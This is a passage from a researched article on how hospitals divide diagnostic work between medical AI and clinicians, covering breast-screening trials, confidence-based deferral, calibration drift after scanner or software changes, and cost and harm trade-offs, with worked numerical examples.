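Entropy is 1 when p is 50% and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. A region at 30% has an entropy of 0.88, and a region at 5% or 95% has an entropy of 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.7, for example, radiologists would read the exam with the 30% region, and the AI would clear the woman with the 5% region and recall the woman with the 95% region.

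A cut-off of 0.7 sends radiologists every exam whose most suspicious region has a probability between about 19% and 81%. The Dutch rule is therefore a middle-range rule like the one in the knee MRI study, except that the AI decides alone outside the range. It also resembles the policy that Agarwal and colleagues derived for chest X-rays, which rarely shows radiologists the AI's prediction.

The researchers chose the cut-offs on half of the women and tested them on the other half. Under the rule, radiologists would still have read 61.9% of the exams. Per 1,000 exams, the rule found almost as many cancers as ordinary double reading (6.6 and 6.7) and led to almost as many recalls (23.6 and 23.9). The AI's AUC (ranking accuracy) was 0.96 on exams where its prediction was classed as certain and 0.87 on the rest. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom told Allegretto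 that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams with uncertain predictions.

Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the AI would have confidently classed only one as normal, a case of DCIS in a woman of 52. One of her two radiologists had also judged the exam normal. The entropy for her exam was 0.57, which corresponds to a cancer probability of about 13%. This could count as "certain" because the AI's probabilities were far too high. In the exams classed as uncertain, the most suspicious region must have had a probability above 13%, yet fewer than 1% of those women had cancer. The rule worked because the researchers fitted the cut-offs to past results, so another programme would have to fit its own.

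Sorting by the malignancy score alone saved much less work. When the AI cleared the lower-scoring exams, radiologists had to read the other 91.1% to match double reading. The comparison somewhat favors the Dutch rule, which also lets the AI recall women whom the radiologists had wrongly cleared. In a simulation, an AI that only clears exams can miss cancers but can't find additional ones. Verboom also says in AJMC's *Uncertainty Metrics in AI-Assisted Mammograms Screenings* (2025) that her model was weaker than the best available. A stronger model might safely clear many more exams by score alone.

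The AI would have made 19% of the recalls without any radiologist. Verboom suggests that a radiologist review these cases and explain the recall to the woman. That would add only four or five exams per 1,000, and many patients would probably welcome it. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, a survey at a breast clinic, 66.9% of respondents objected to AI being the only reader of their mammogram.

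The simulation can't show how radiologists would behave if the AI removed many of the easier exams. The remaining exams came more often from younger women with dense breasts and may take longer to read, so a 38% cut in exams could save less than 38% of radiologists' time. All the data came from one screening unit that used one manufacturer's machines.

### The Swedish trial: a second reader for the highest scores

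MASAI tested its rule on real screening decisions and randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the design. The AI, Transpara, scores each exam from 1 to 10, and its developer set the scale so that about a tenth of exams get each score. A 5 therefore means the exam is near the middle of the ranking and does not show whether the AI is unsure.

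One radiologist read each exam scored 1 to 9, and two read each exam scored 10. The table covers the first 40,000 women in the AI group, except for 306 whose exams the AI could not score.

| AI score | Trial's name for it | Readers | AI marks on the image | Exams | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Low risk | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | Intermediate risk | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
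| 10 | High risk | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

"Intermediate" here describes the AI score. Women with intermediate scores were slightly less likely to have a cancer found than the average woman in the AI group (6.1 per 1,000).

Radiologists saw the score for every exam, both in their worklist and beside the images. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas and scored each one. Radiologists first read the images without these marks and then turned the marks on. The software flagged the top 1% of exams as "extra high risk", and radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

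Vara's designers hid middle-range predictions to avoid biasing radiologists, but Lång and colleagues wanted to use that bias. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an exam was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk.

The results below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and the follow-up by Gommers and colleagues.

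| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| False positives per 1,000 | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Recalls also increased, but this could be due to chance. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Low-grade DCIS, the kind least likely to become dangerous, did not increase.

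The trial's main purpose was to check that interval cancers did not rise by more than 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met that goal. It did not show that AI prevents interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 18%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reports a 12% reduction as an established result. Gommers and colleagues say the trial was not large enough to show superiority, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

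The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings. The true reduction in interval cancers could be larger than the observed one, but many of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still help some of the women, but it will have led to unnecessary treatment for others.

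This also affects the rise in sensitivity, because interval cancers count as missed. If the AI group had matched the control group's 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

Radiologists often overruled the AI. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the AI flagged 490 exams as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of those women, and 136 had cancer. Hernström and colleagues take the low recall rate as evidence that radiologists should have the final say.

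If the AI had recalled all 490 women, at least 28% of them would have had cancer, compared with 25% of the women recalled after ordinary double reading. Automatic recall looks acceptable by that measure, but it would have added 301 recalls that radiologists had judged unnecessary, raising the total in the AI group by 35%.

MASAI offers only limited evidence on which scores to show radiologists, because it changed the number of readers, showed them scores and added marks all at once. The good overall result makes it unlikely that showing scores did great harm. But no group of radiologists worked with some of the scores hidden, so the trial can't show whether hiding them would have been better.

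The effect may also change as radiologists get used to the AI. The increase in cancers found rose from 20% in the first report, on 80,000 women, to 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the AI and came to trust it more. Lång and colleagues warn that growing trust could eventually become over-reliance. The trial had only 16 radiologists, all at one hospital unit and most very experienced, so its results may not apply to less experienced readers working alone.

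### The Spanish trial: no human reader for low-risk exams

In Sweden, at least one radiologist read every exam. In Spain, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, tested a process in which AI cleared low-risk exams by itself. Two radiologists read the remaining exams with AI support, according to RT Medical. The study included 31,301 women in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024.

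The trial had a paired design, in which every exam went through both the AI process and standard double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI. No woman therefore depended on the AI alone. Pairing also avoids the problem in PRAIM, where the two groups contained different kinds of exams. But because every woman's exam went through both processes, the trial can't compare women's later outcomes under each.

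The AI process cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%), according to the abstract published by the Institut national du cancer. The trial tested for non-inferiority, meaning that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The AI process failed that test for recalls. The additional recalls must have come from the roughly one-third of exams that radiologists read with AI support, because the AI recalled nobody on its own.

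Cancer detection and recalls rose by about the same proportion, so the chance that a recalled woman had cancer hardly changed. Whether the extra recalls are acceptable depends on the type of imaging. With ordinary mammography, the AI process found 1.6 more cancers and led to about 13 more recalls per 1,000 women, or roughly eight more recalls for each additional cancer. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays taken at several angles, both rates were stable and the workload fell by 65.5%.

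### When sharing the work costs less

Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making in screening mammography*, compare the costs of three strategies for an American healthcare organisation: a radiologist reads every exam, the AI decides every exam, or the AI clears the low-risk exams and passes the rest to a radiologist. They call only the third strategy delegation. It resembles the Spanish process, except that only one radiologist reads each remaining exam, without help from the AI.

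In their model, the organisation pays for the AI, the radiologist's reading, follow-up tests and legal claims over missed cancers. Radiologists catch 85.6% of cancers and wrongly recall 9.5% of healthy women. If the AI's score implies a probability p of cancer, paying a radiologist to read the exam saves money when

0.856 × p × (cost of a missed cancer − cost of follow-up) − 0.095 × (1 − p) × cost of follow-up > cost of a reading

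Ahsen and colleagues put the cost of a radiologist's reading at $167 and that of a missed cancer at $756,000 in their lower estimate. If follow-up costs about $1,920, the middle of their range, a reading pays for itself when the chance of cancer is above about 1 in 1,850. The average woman in their analysis has a chance of about 1 in 790, so having a radiologist read every exam is better than having none read. But the organisation would save money if the AI could reliably identify exams where the chance is below 1 in 1,850 and clear them without a radiologist.

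Disease prevalence determines how many exams fall below that line. Where cancer is more common, the AI can clear fewer exams, and where cancer is very rare, a radiologist may not be worth the cost for most exams. Ahsen and colleagues identify a critical prevalence, equal to the cost of follow-up divided by the cost of a missed cancer, or about 0.25% with these figures. Above this threshold, following up every woman would be cheaper than following up none. Breast cancer is below it, with a prevalence of 0.127% in their analysis. Whether prevalence is above or below the threshold, if radiologists are accurate enough to justify their cost, the cheapest strategy generally changes as the AI improves, from radiologists alone to delegation and then to AI alone.

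Liability also affects how many exams radiologists should read. If a missed cancer costs $1.16 million, the higher estimate, the line moves to about 1 in 2,800 and radiologists should read more. If the law made an AI's mistakes more expensive than a radiologist's, organisations would have a reason to go back to radiologists alone, even when the AI was more accurate. Ahsen and colleagues suggest that governments could use such liability rules to slow the adoption of AI.

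They tested the strategies on 25,657 mammograms with 18 algorithms from a contest in which no algorithm beat the radiologists. With the best algorithm, delegation cut the cost per exam from $498 to $344 when AI and liability were cheap, and from $553 to $457 when both were expensive. At the higher costs, delegation was the best strategy for only the top four algorithms.

These savings are probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same exams they used to measure the costs. They also matched each sample to the low cancer rate in the population, which left about 32 cancers per sample. One more missed cancer would add about $30 to the average cost of an exam. The equations behind their general conclusions, and the break-even points above, assume that radiologists are equally accurate whatever the AI's score, but Verboom found that radiologists made more mistakes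 where the AI was unsure.

A bigger problem is how Ahsen and colleagues price a missed cancer. They describe the price as an expected cost that allows for the chance of a lawsuit, but they use the average payment in claims that succeeded. If only one missed cancer in ten led to such a payment, the line would move to about 1 in 180, and the organisation would save money by having no radiologist read most exams, even though the women would be no less ill. Because the calculation counts harm to patients only through lawsuits, an organisation can use it to find the cheapest policy but not to judge what is good for patients.

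*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography* measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. AI-supported screening gained 10.8 QALYs over ordinary double reading when two radiologists read exams with AI scores of 8 to 10. The version that cut screening costs the most left lower-scoring exams to the AI and had one radiologist read the rest, but it gained only 5.2 QALYs.

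*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, by contrast, found that AI alone gained more QALYs than AI-assisted reading and was the better choice if society would pay more than about 35,000 to 40,000 Singapore dollars per QALY. The result depended mostly on specificity, because even a small rise in false alarms is expensive when nearly everyone screened is healthy.

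### Doubtful exams or dangerous ones

Under the Dutch rule, humans read the exams on which the AI is most likely to be wrong, whereas the Swedish rule assigns more readers to the exams most likely to show cancer, so the two rules select different groups of women. In the Dutch simulation, cancer was about as common in exams the AI scored as uncertain (8.6 per 1,000) as in those it scored as certain (9.8 per 1,000). In the first 40,000 women of MASAI's AI group, the 7% of exams read by two radiologists contained 85% of the cancers that screening found.

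The choice between the rules depends on where a second radiologist would help most. If the AI is nearly always right about its most suspicious exams, a second radiologist will seldom improve the outcome there and could do more good on doubtful exams. The MASAI figures count against that assumption, since most women with extra-high-risk exams, the top 1%, did not turn out to have cancer.

The Swedish rule may assign too few radiologists to exams that the AI can't classify confidently. Such an exam could get a score of 9, and one radiologist would then read it with the AI's score and marks on the screen. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists did worse when they saw an uncertain AI prediction. The Dutch rule would assign the same exam to two radiologists and show them nothing from the AI.

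A programme could combine the two by assigning two unassisted readers to exams where the AI's prediction is uncertain and having a radiologist check every recall the AI proposes. In the Dutch simulation, radiologists would then have read about 62% of exams, far more than the Spanish process requires. No trial has compared the Dutch and Swedish rules. Verboom's team plans a prospective study of its rule, which would give the first evidence of how radiologists read when most of their exams are those with uncertain AI predictions.

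## Whether the AI's confidence can be trusted to sort cases

The Dutch rule lets the AI decide only when its prediction is confident, and the knee MRI rule hides only middle-range answers. Both rules rely on the AI's errors clustering where it is unsure, which research from 2025 and 2026 only partly supports. Confident predictions are usually right more often than unsure ones, but they can still account for most of the errors, and the score that counts as "confident" changes with the scanner and software.

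### Confident errors

*From Classification to Clinical Trust* (2026) tested an AI that classifies brain tumours on MRI. It got 19 of 450 scans wrong.

| AI's confidence | Scans | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 435 | 15 | 3.4% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 15 | 4 | 27% |

Answers with confidence below 0.9 were about eight times as likely to be wrong as the rest. But hiding them would have removed only 4 of the 19 errors, because the AI's confidence was 0.9 or higher on nearly all the scans. Better calibration would not have helped much, because the average gap between the AI's confidence and its accuracy was already under two percentage points.

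An AI for bone lesions on X-rays showed the opposite pattern. *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata* (2026) reported that even the AI's most confident errors had a confidence of no more than 0.78, so sending every case below 0.80 to a person would have caught them all. However, the researchers looked only at the best-performing test runs and suggested the cut-off after seeing the errors.

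A hospital therefore can't assume either pattern. It has to count how many of its own AI's errors are confident ones.

### RadLE 2.0: general models that can answer "I don't know"

Many people already show their scans to general-purpose AI models, which can state their confidence in words or numbers. RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam"), a 2026 benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests whether such models recognise the cases they can't diagnose. Sixteen models tried to diagnose 200 cases, rated their confidence from 0 to 4, and could answer "I don't know", according to The Decoder's article *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

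A correct answer with high confidence earned full points, and a wrong one lost the same number. "I don't know" scored zero, so a confident guess gained points on average only if it was more likely to be right than wrong.

Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The most accurate model did not have the most useful confidence. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, close to the radiologists', but Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing cases to a human. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. Several models would have scored much better if they had answered less often.

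These results will soon be out of date. On the first version of the test, the best model was right about 30% of the time in September 2025. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for radiologists. The lab does not appear to have published RadLE 2.0 results for newer models by early December 2026. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* covers some of them, but it tests whether models escalate the right patients, not whether they can read scans. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 73.5 points, but was not statistically distinguishable from the next four models. The weakest of the 20 models, Llama 3.1 8B, scored worse than a policy of escalating every patient.

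Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and checking how often the answer changes. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this with 34 models and 200 written radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. Confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. About two-thirds of those wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80%.

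Giving the models a report compiled from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, raised their accuracy from 73.5% to 78.1%, but confident harmful errors stayed at 8.0% of all answers, and average confidence on harmful errors rose to 93.0%. Agreement between models was also not a safe sign of a correct answer. When the researchers had groups of three models vote, all three chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions.

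RadLE and the written questions test general models, not the specialised software behind the breast-screening rules. Their results are a reason not to sort patients by a chatbot's stated confidence, but they provide little evidence on whether a mammography score can be used to sort them.

### When the scanner, the software or the patients change

The more common problem with specialised software is that its scores shift. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes a regional screening programme in the UK where the AI would have recalled 48.3% of women at the vendor's recommended cut-off. Local calibration brought this down to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. The programme needed a separate cut-off for each version of the machines' software, even though the AI had not changed.

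*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) likewise found that the imaging equipment's manufacturer had an extreme effect on the right cut-off. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), the AI flagged nearly a third fewer exams when each of three devices had its own cut-off. Even then, the AI would have sent at least twice as many exams to consensus conferences as the existing screening programme did.

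Updating the AI has similar effects. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a 2026 paper on tuberculosis screening, describes a new version of the Lunit chest X-ray software that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. With the old cut-off, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. Recalibrating the new version restored its sensitivity to 90%, but its specificity was not significantly better than the old version's.

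*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of Transpara, the AI used in the Swedish trial, on 737 cancers found by screening. The newer version raised the scores of 58 cancers to the maximum of 10 and lowered the scores of 11 that had been at 10. Under the Swedish rule, 58 of these women would have gained a second radiologist after the update, and 11 others would have lost one.

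Errors can be harder to fix when an AI's new patients differ from those it was trained on. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) trained three kinds of AI on CT scans from 103 patients and tested them on 133 patients from two other hospitals. The training scans contained almost no small tumours, and the models missed about two-thirds of the small tumours at the new hospitals. All three failed on the same patients, so checking one against another would not have helped.

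All three models were poorly calibrated at the new hospitals, but they still tended to be more accurate when they were more confident. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) also found that withholding an AI's least certain predictions made the remaining ones more reliable, even on images unlike its training data. In these studies, the ranking of cases by confidence held up better in new settings than the confidence scores themselves. This favours continuing to sort cases by confidence but resetting the cut-offs at each site.

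### Conformal prediction and the COMPOSER sepsis system

A rule that withholds the AI only when its score is in the middle range can't flag a patient who is unlike past cases but gets an extreme score. Conformal prediction methods compare each new case with past cases before the AI gives an answer.

In the usual version, developers run the AI on past patients whose diagnoses they know. They record how strongly the AI supported each correct diagnosis and set a cut-off that 95% of the correct diagnoses pass. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis that passes. The AI gives a diagnosis if the list contains exactly one, and abstains if it contains several or none.

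About 95% of lists should then contain the correct diagnosis, but lists with only one diagnosis may be right less often. Suppose the software produces lists for 1,000 patients, and 50 omit the correct diagnosis. If 200 lists contain two diagnoses and all of those include the correct one, the 50 errors fall among the 800 lists with a single diagnosis, and 6.25% of those are wrong.

The 95% guarantee also requires new patients to resemble the past ones. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a 2026 study of pancreatic cancer, reached only about 85% on a different group of patients, despite aiming for 95%. Recalibration can fix this. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026) used 1,000 images from a new source to reset the cut-off, and 94.6% of the lists for another 1,000 images then contained the correct answer.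 A list can still be unhelpful if it includes unlikely answers, as the lists in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) often did, although they reliably included the correct class.

An early medical system that abstains in a related way is COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours ahead from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe how it works. Each hour, the software condenses the patient's data into a short list of numbers, giving less weight to old measurements. It then compares those numbers with two stored sets of past cases, one with sepsis and one without. For each set it calculates

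p = number of stored cases at least as unusual as this patient / number of stored cases

If p is above 0.05 for either set, the patient is similar enough to the stored cases to get a risk score. Otherwise the software labels her "indeterminate" and gives no score. For example, if 30 of 1,000 stored sepsis cases are as unusual as she is, p is 0.03 and she doesn't fit that set. But if 120 of 1,000 stored cases without sepsis are as unusual, p is 0.12 for that set, so she gets a score.

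"Indeterminate" here means that the patient is unlike past cases, not that the score is in the middle range. A patient who resembles many past cases can get a score of 0.5, while an unusual patient gets no score, even if it would have been extreme.

In records from 515,720 patients in two American health systems, COMPOSER labelled about 20% of hourly readings indeterminate in patients without sepsis and 8% in patients with it. Only about 1% of patients with sepsis had no usable prediction in the period when a warning would have helped. COMPOSER raised 77–85% fewer false alarms than simpler software, but the two also differed in other ways, so the indeterminate labels may not explain the whole reduction.

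Shashikumar and colleagues admitted that it was unclear how clinicians should treat a patient with an indeterminate result differently from one with a low score. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more treatments when an AI withheld its answer, which suggests that this lack of clarity matters.

Two emergency departments in San Diego later used COMPOSER to alert nurses to patients at risk. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients before and after the departments began using the software. Of the patients with sepsis, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with an expected 11.4% without the software (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The study was not randomised, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. It also can't show whether abstaining contributed,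 because no group used a version that always gave a score.

A 2025 version looks for new information when a score is uncertain. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) had a language model search the clinical notes of patients with scores from 0.5 to 0.75 for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. The system then raised an alarm only if severe sepsis was among the five most likely diagnoses and the notes suggested a bacterial infection. Over six weeks in the same emergency departments, this raised the share of alarms that were correct from 25.1% to 58.2%, while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. The approach is promising for other middle-range cases because the notes contain information that the original score did not use, but the study measured alarms, not patients' outcomes.

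Developers can also show clinicians how reliable each prediction is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a mammography AI that does this. Its sensitivity was 93%, and 94.6% of the exams it cleared had no cancer. If only 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, as in German screening, clearing everyone would be right 99.4% of the time, so the test exams must have included far more cancers than ordinary screening does. In the knee MRI study, showing clinicians the AI's confidence did not stop them from following bad advice.

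### CoDoC: learning when to defer

COMPOSER abstains without checking whether a clinician would do better. CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, uses past cases to make that comparison. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) first described CoDoC, so its results predate the current generation of AI.

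CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis. At each score, it estimates how much better the clinician does than the AI:

clinician's advantage = λ × (her extra correct decisions on diseased patients) + (1 − λ) × (her extra correct decisions on healthy patients)

"Extra" means relative to the AI, as a share of all diseased or all healthy patients, and λ is the weight the hospital gives to finding disease. If the advantage at a new patient's score is positive, the case goes to a clinician who does not see the AI's answer; otherwise, the AI decides.

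With few past cancers, many ranges of scores would fit the data equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. With large data sets this made almost no difference, but with a small one it worked better than searching for the best cut-offs. A similar method might have improved the range in the knee MRI study, which was based on only 16 scans.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past exams from 25,856 women in British breast screening. The sensitivities are low because the study counted every cancer that doctors confirmed within 39 months.

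| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC with double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The paper's abstract reports 25% fewer false positives than double reading, but these specificities imply a reduction of about 20%. Either would be a substantial gain with a third of the readings. However, the study combined decisions radiologists had already made, so nobody worked under the rule, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical.

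CoDoC also helped in an American population that the AI had not trained on, where the AI's performance on its own dropped. After the researchers tuned CoDoC on 8,783 local exams, 139 of them with cancer, its specificity was 3.2 percentage points higher than a radiologist's and 4.9 points higher than the AI's. Its sensitivity was not clearly lower than either's, and it needed a radiologist for fewer than half of the exams.

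In a tuberculosis study using chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems, but not the two most accurate. For those two, the researchers then let the rule use up to ten separate score ranges and fitted it directly to the test data. This should have made the rule look better than it was, but there was still almost nothing to gain. The scores did not identify a group of patients for whom radiologists outperformed the AI by enough to improve the results. A hospital can run the same check on its own data before it builds a sorting rule.

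CoDoC doesn't cover cases where the clinician sees the AI's answer, so it can't show whether assistance would be better. It also doesn't account for which disease is involved. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rule that does. Software would predict when a radiologist is likely to disagree with the AI, and require her to answer yes or no if the finding is urgent. In a simulation based on 9,775 patients in Vietnam, this reduced radiologists' workload by an estimated 4.8%. But a single radiologist had read over 99% of the X-rays, so the rule might fit one person's habits.

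### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital uses an AI score to divide 1,000 patients into three bands. A missed disease adds 10 penalty points, a false alarm adds 1, and clinicians' time adds none. Working alone, the AI clears every patient in the low band, flags every patient in the high band, and splits the middle band at its midpoint. Each cell gives the total penalty, followed by the missed diseases and false alarms.

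| AI score | Patients (with disease) | AI alone | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 (4) | 40 (4 missed, 0 false) | 52 (1 missed, 42 false) | 48 (2 missed, 28 false) |
| Middle | 200 (40) | 170 (10 missed, 70 false) | 100 (6 missed, 40 false) | 125 (8 missed, 45 false) |
| High | 100 (70) | 30 (0 missed, 30 false) | 60 (5 missed, 10 false) | 25 (1 missed, 15 false) |

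The least harmful policy is to leave the low band to the AI, withhold the AI's answer in the middle band, and show it in the high band. The total harm is 40 + 100 + 25 = 165, with 11 missed diseases. If a missed disease were more than 14 times as bad as a false alarm, a clinician working alone would be the least harmful option in the low band too.

Now the hospital buys a new scanner, which lowers every score without changing the patients' ranking. The 100 lowest-scoring patients in the middle band, 10 of whom have the disease, drop into the low band. The 20 lowest-scoring patients in the high band, 10 of whom have it, drop into the middle band.

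| AI score | Patients (with disease) | AI alone | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 (14) | 140 (14 missed, 0 false) | 94 (3 missed, 64 false) | 108 (7 missed, 38 false) |
| Middle | 120 (40) | 310 (30 missed, 10 false) | 71 (5 missed, 21 false) | 114 (9 missed, 24 false) |
| High | 80 (60) | 20 (0 missed, 20 false) | 47 (4 missed, 7 false) | 18 (1 missed, 8 false) |

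If the hospital keeps its old policy, the cost rises to 140 + 71 + 18 = 229, and missed diseases rise from 11 to 20. Yet the hospital may think things are going well, because false alarms fall from 55 to 29 and clinicians assess 200 patients instead of 300. The AUC doesn't change, because the patients are still ranked in the same order.

With the new scores, the lowest-cost option for the low band is to have clinicians work without AI. This reduces the total cost to 183, but clinicians then have to assess all 1,000 patients. Recalibrating the scores is better because it returns every patient to their original band and brings the total cost back to 165.

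### What a hospital has to measure first

The hospital in the example could detect the problem only by finding out what happened to patients the AI had cleared. *Beyond overall accuracy* recommends confirming the diagnosis in every patient, or in a random sample of those the AI calls negative, with a statistical adjustment for the sampling. The sample has to be large, because among 100 patients from the low band the hospital would expect about 0.6 cases of disease before the new scanner and 1.75 after it, a difference too small to detect reliably. Even if 300 cleared patients all turn out to be healthy, the true rate of missed disease could still be about 1%.

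A change in the share of patients in each band gives an earlier warning, because the hospital doesn't have to wait for diagnoses to see it. In the example, the low band grew from 70% to 80% of patients as soon as the scanner changed. Shashikumar and colleagues suggested a similar check for COMPOSER, in which a change in the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases would trigger a review. Such a change could also mean that the hospital is seeing different patients, so it justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that calibration has failed.

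The hospital also needs to know how often its clinicians miss disease and raise false alarms in each band, with and without the AI's answer. Past records can supply the figures without AI if its clinicians previously worked without it. But a fair comparison requires showing or hiding the answer at random within each band, with enough middle-range patients to compare missed disease and false alarms separately.

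All these measurements apply to one version of the AI on one set of machines. *Beyond overall accuracy* therefore advises treating a software update as a change to a clinical intervention. The hospital would block automatic updates, run the new version in the background on its own patients, reset the cut-offs, and keep a way to return to the old version.

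## The argument for human decision-makers when AI is more accurate on average

A hospital could take all these measurements, find that its AI makes fewer errors than its doctors, and still want a doctor in charge. There are five main reasons for that, and each faces a serious objection. Being "in charge" can mean making the decision, reviewing a decision the AI has made, or answering to the patient for the outcome, and a good reason for giving a doctor one role may be a poor reason for another.

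### Rare errors that an average hides

Accuracy counts all errors equally, although some do far more harm than others. In an invented example, an AI makes 50 errors per 1,000 patients, 10 of which are dangerous misses, such as a cancer it labels benign. A doctor makes 80 errors, but only 6 are dangerous misses. The remaining errors are false alarms. If a dangerous miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, the harm is

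AI: (10 × 20) + 40 = 240

Doctor: (6 × 20) + 74 = 194

The AI is more accurate, but with these error counts it does more harm if a miss is more than 8.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The hospital has other options, though, and the table adds three of them.

| Who assesses the patients | Dangerous misses | False alarms | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 40 | 240 |
| Doctor alone | 6 | 74 | 194 |
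| AI alone, with a lower threshold | 4 | 90 | 170 |
| Doctor and AI separately, acting on either one's alarm | 2 | Up to 114 | Up to 154 |
| Doctor who accepts most of the AI's all-clears | 8 | 40 | 200 |

With a lower threshold, the AI makes more errors than the doctor (94 compared with 80) but does less harm. The original comparison was therefore a weak argument for choosing the doctor, though it was a good argument against choosing by accuracy.

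A lower threshold helps only if the missed patients had scores just below the old threshold. If the AI gave most of them scores near zero, the hospital might have to accept 440 false alarms to catch the same six patients, and the harm would be 520. This can happen in practice, since the brain tumour AI made most of its errors with high confidence.

Errors can also fall mainly on one group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to a group that was rare in the AI's training data, and 6 of the 10 dangerous misses are among them. Their risk of a dangerous miss is 6%, compared with about 0.4% for everyone else. But doctors can also be less accurate for some groups, and software may be easier to correct than doctors' judgment. In the skin diagnosis experiment by Xu and colleagues, an AI constrained for fairness reduced the gaps in accuracy between skin tones, according to HospiMedica's *New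 Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Jabbour and colleagues found that hospitals can't count on doctors to spot a biased AI.

As the last two rows of the table show, a doctor is most useful when she works separately from the AI and misses different patients, because together they miss very few. If she sees the AI's all-clears first and trusts them, she catches only 2 of its 10 misses, and patients would be slightly better off if she worked alone.

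### Information the AI does not have

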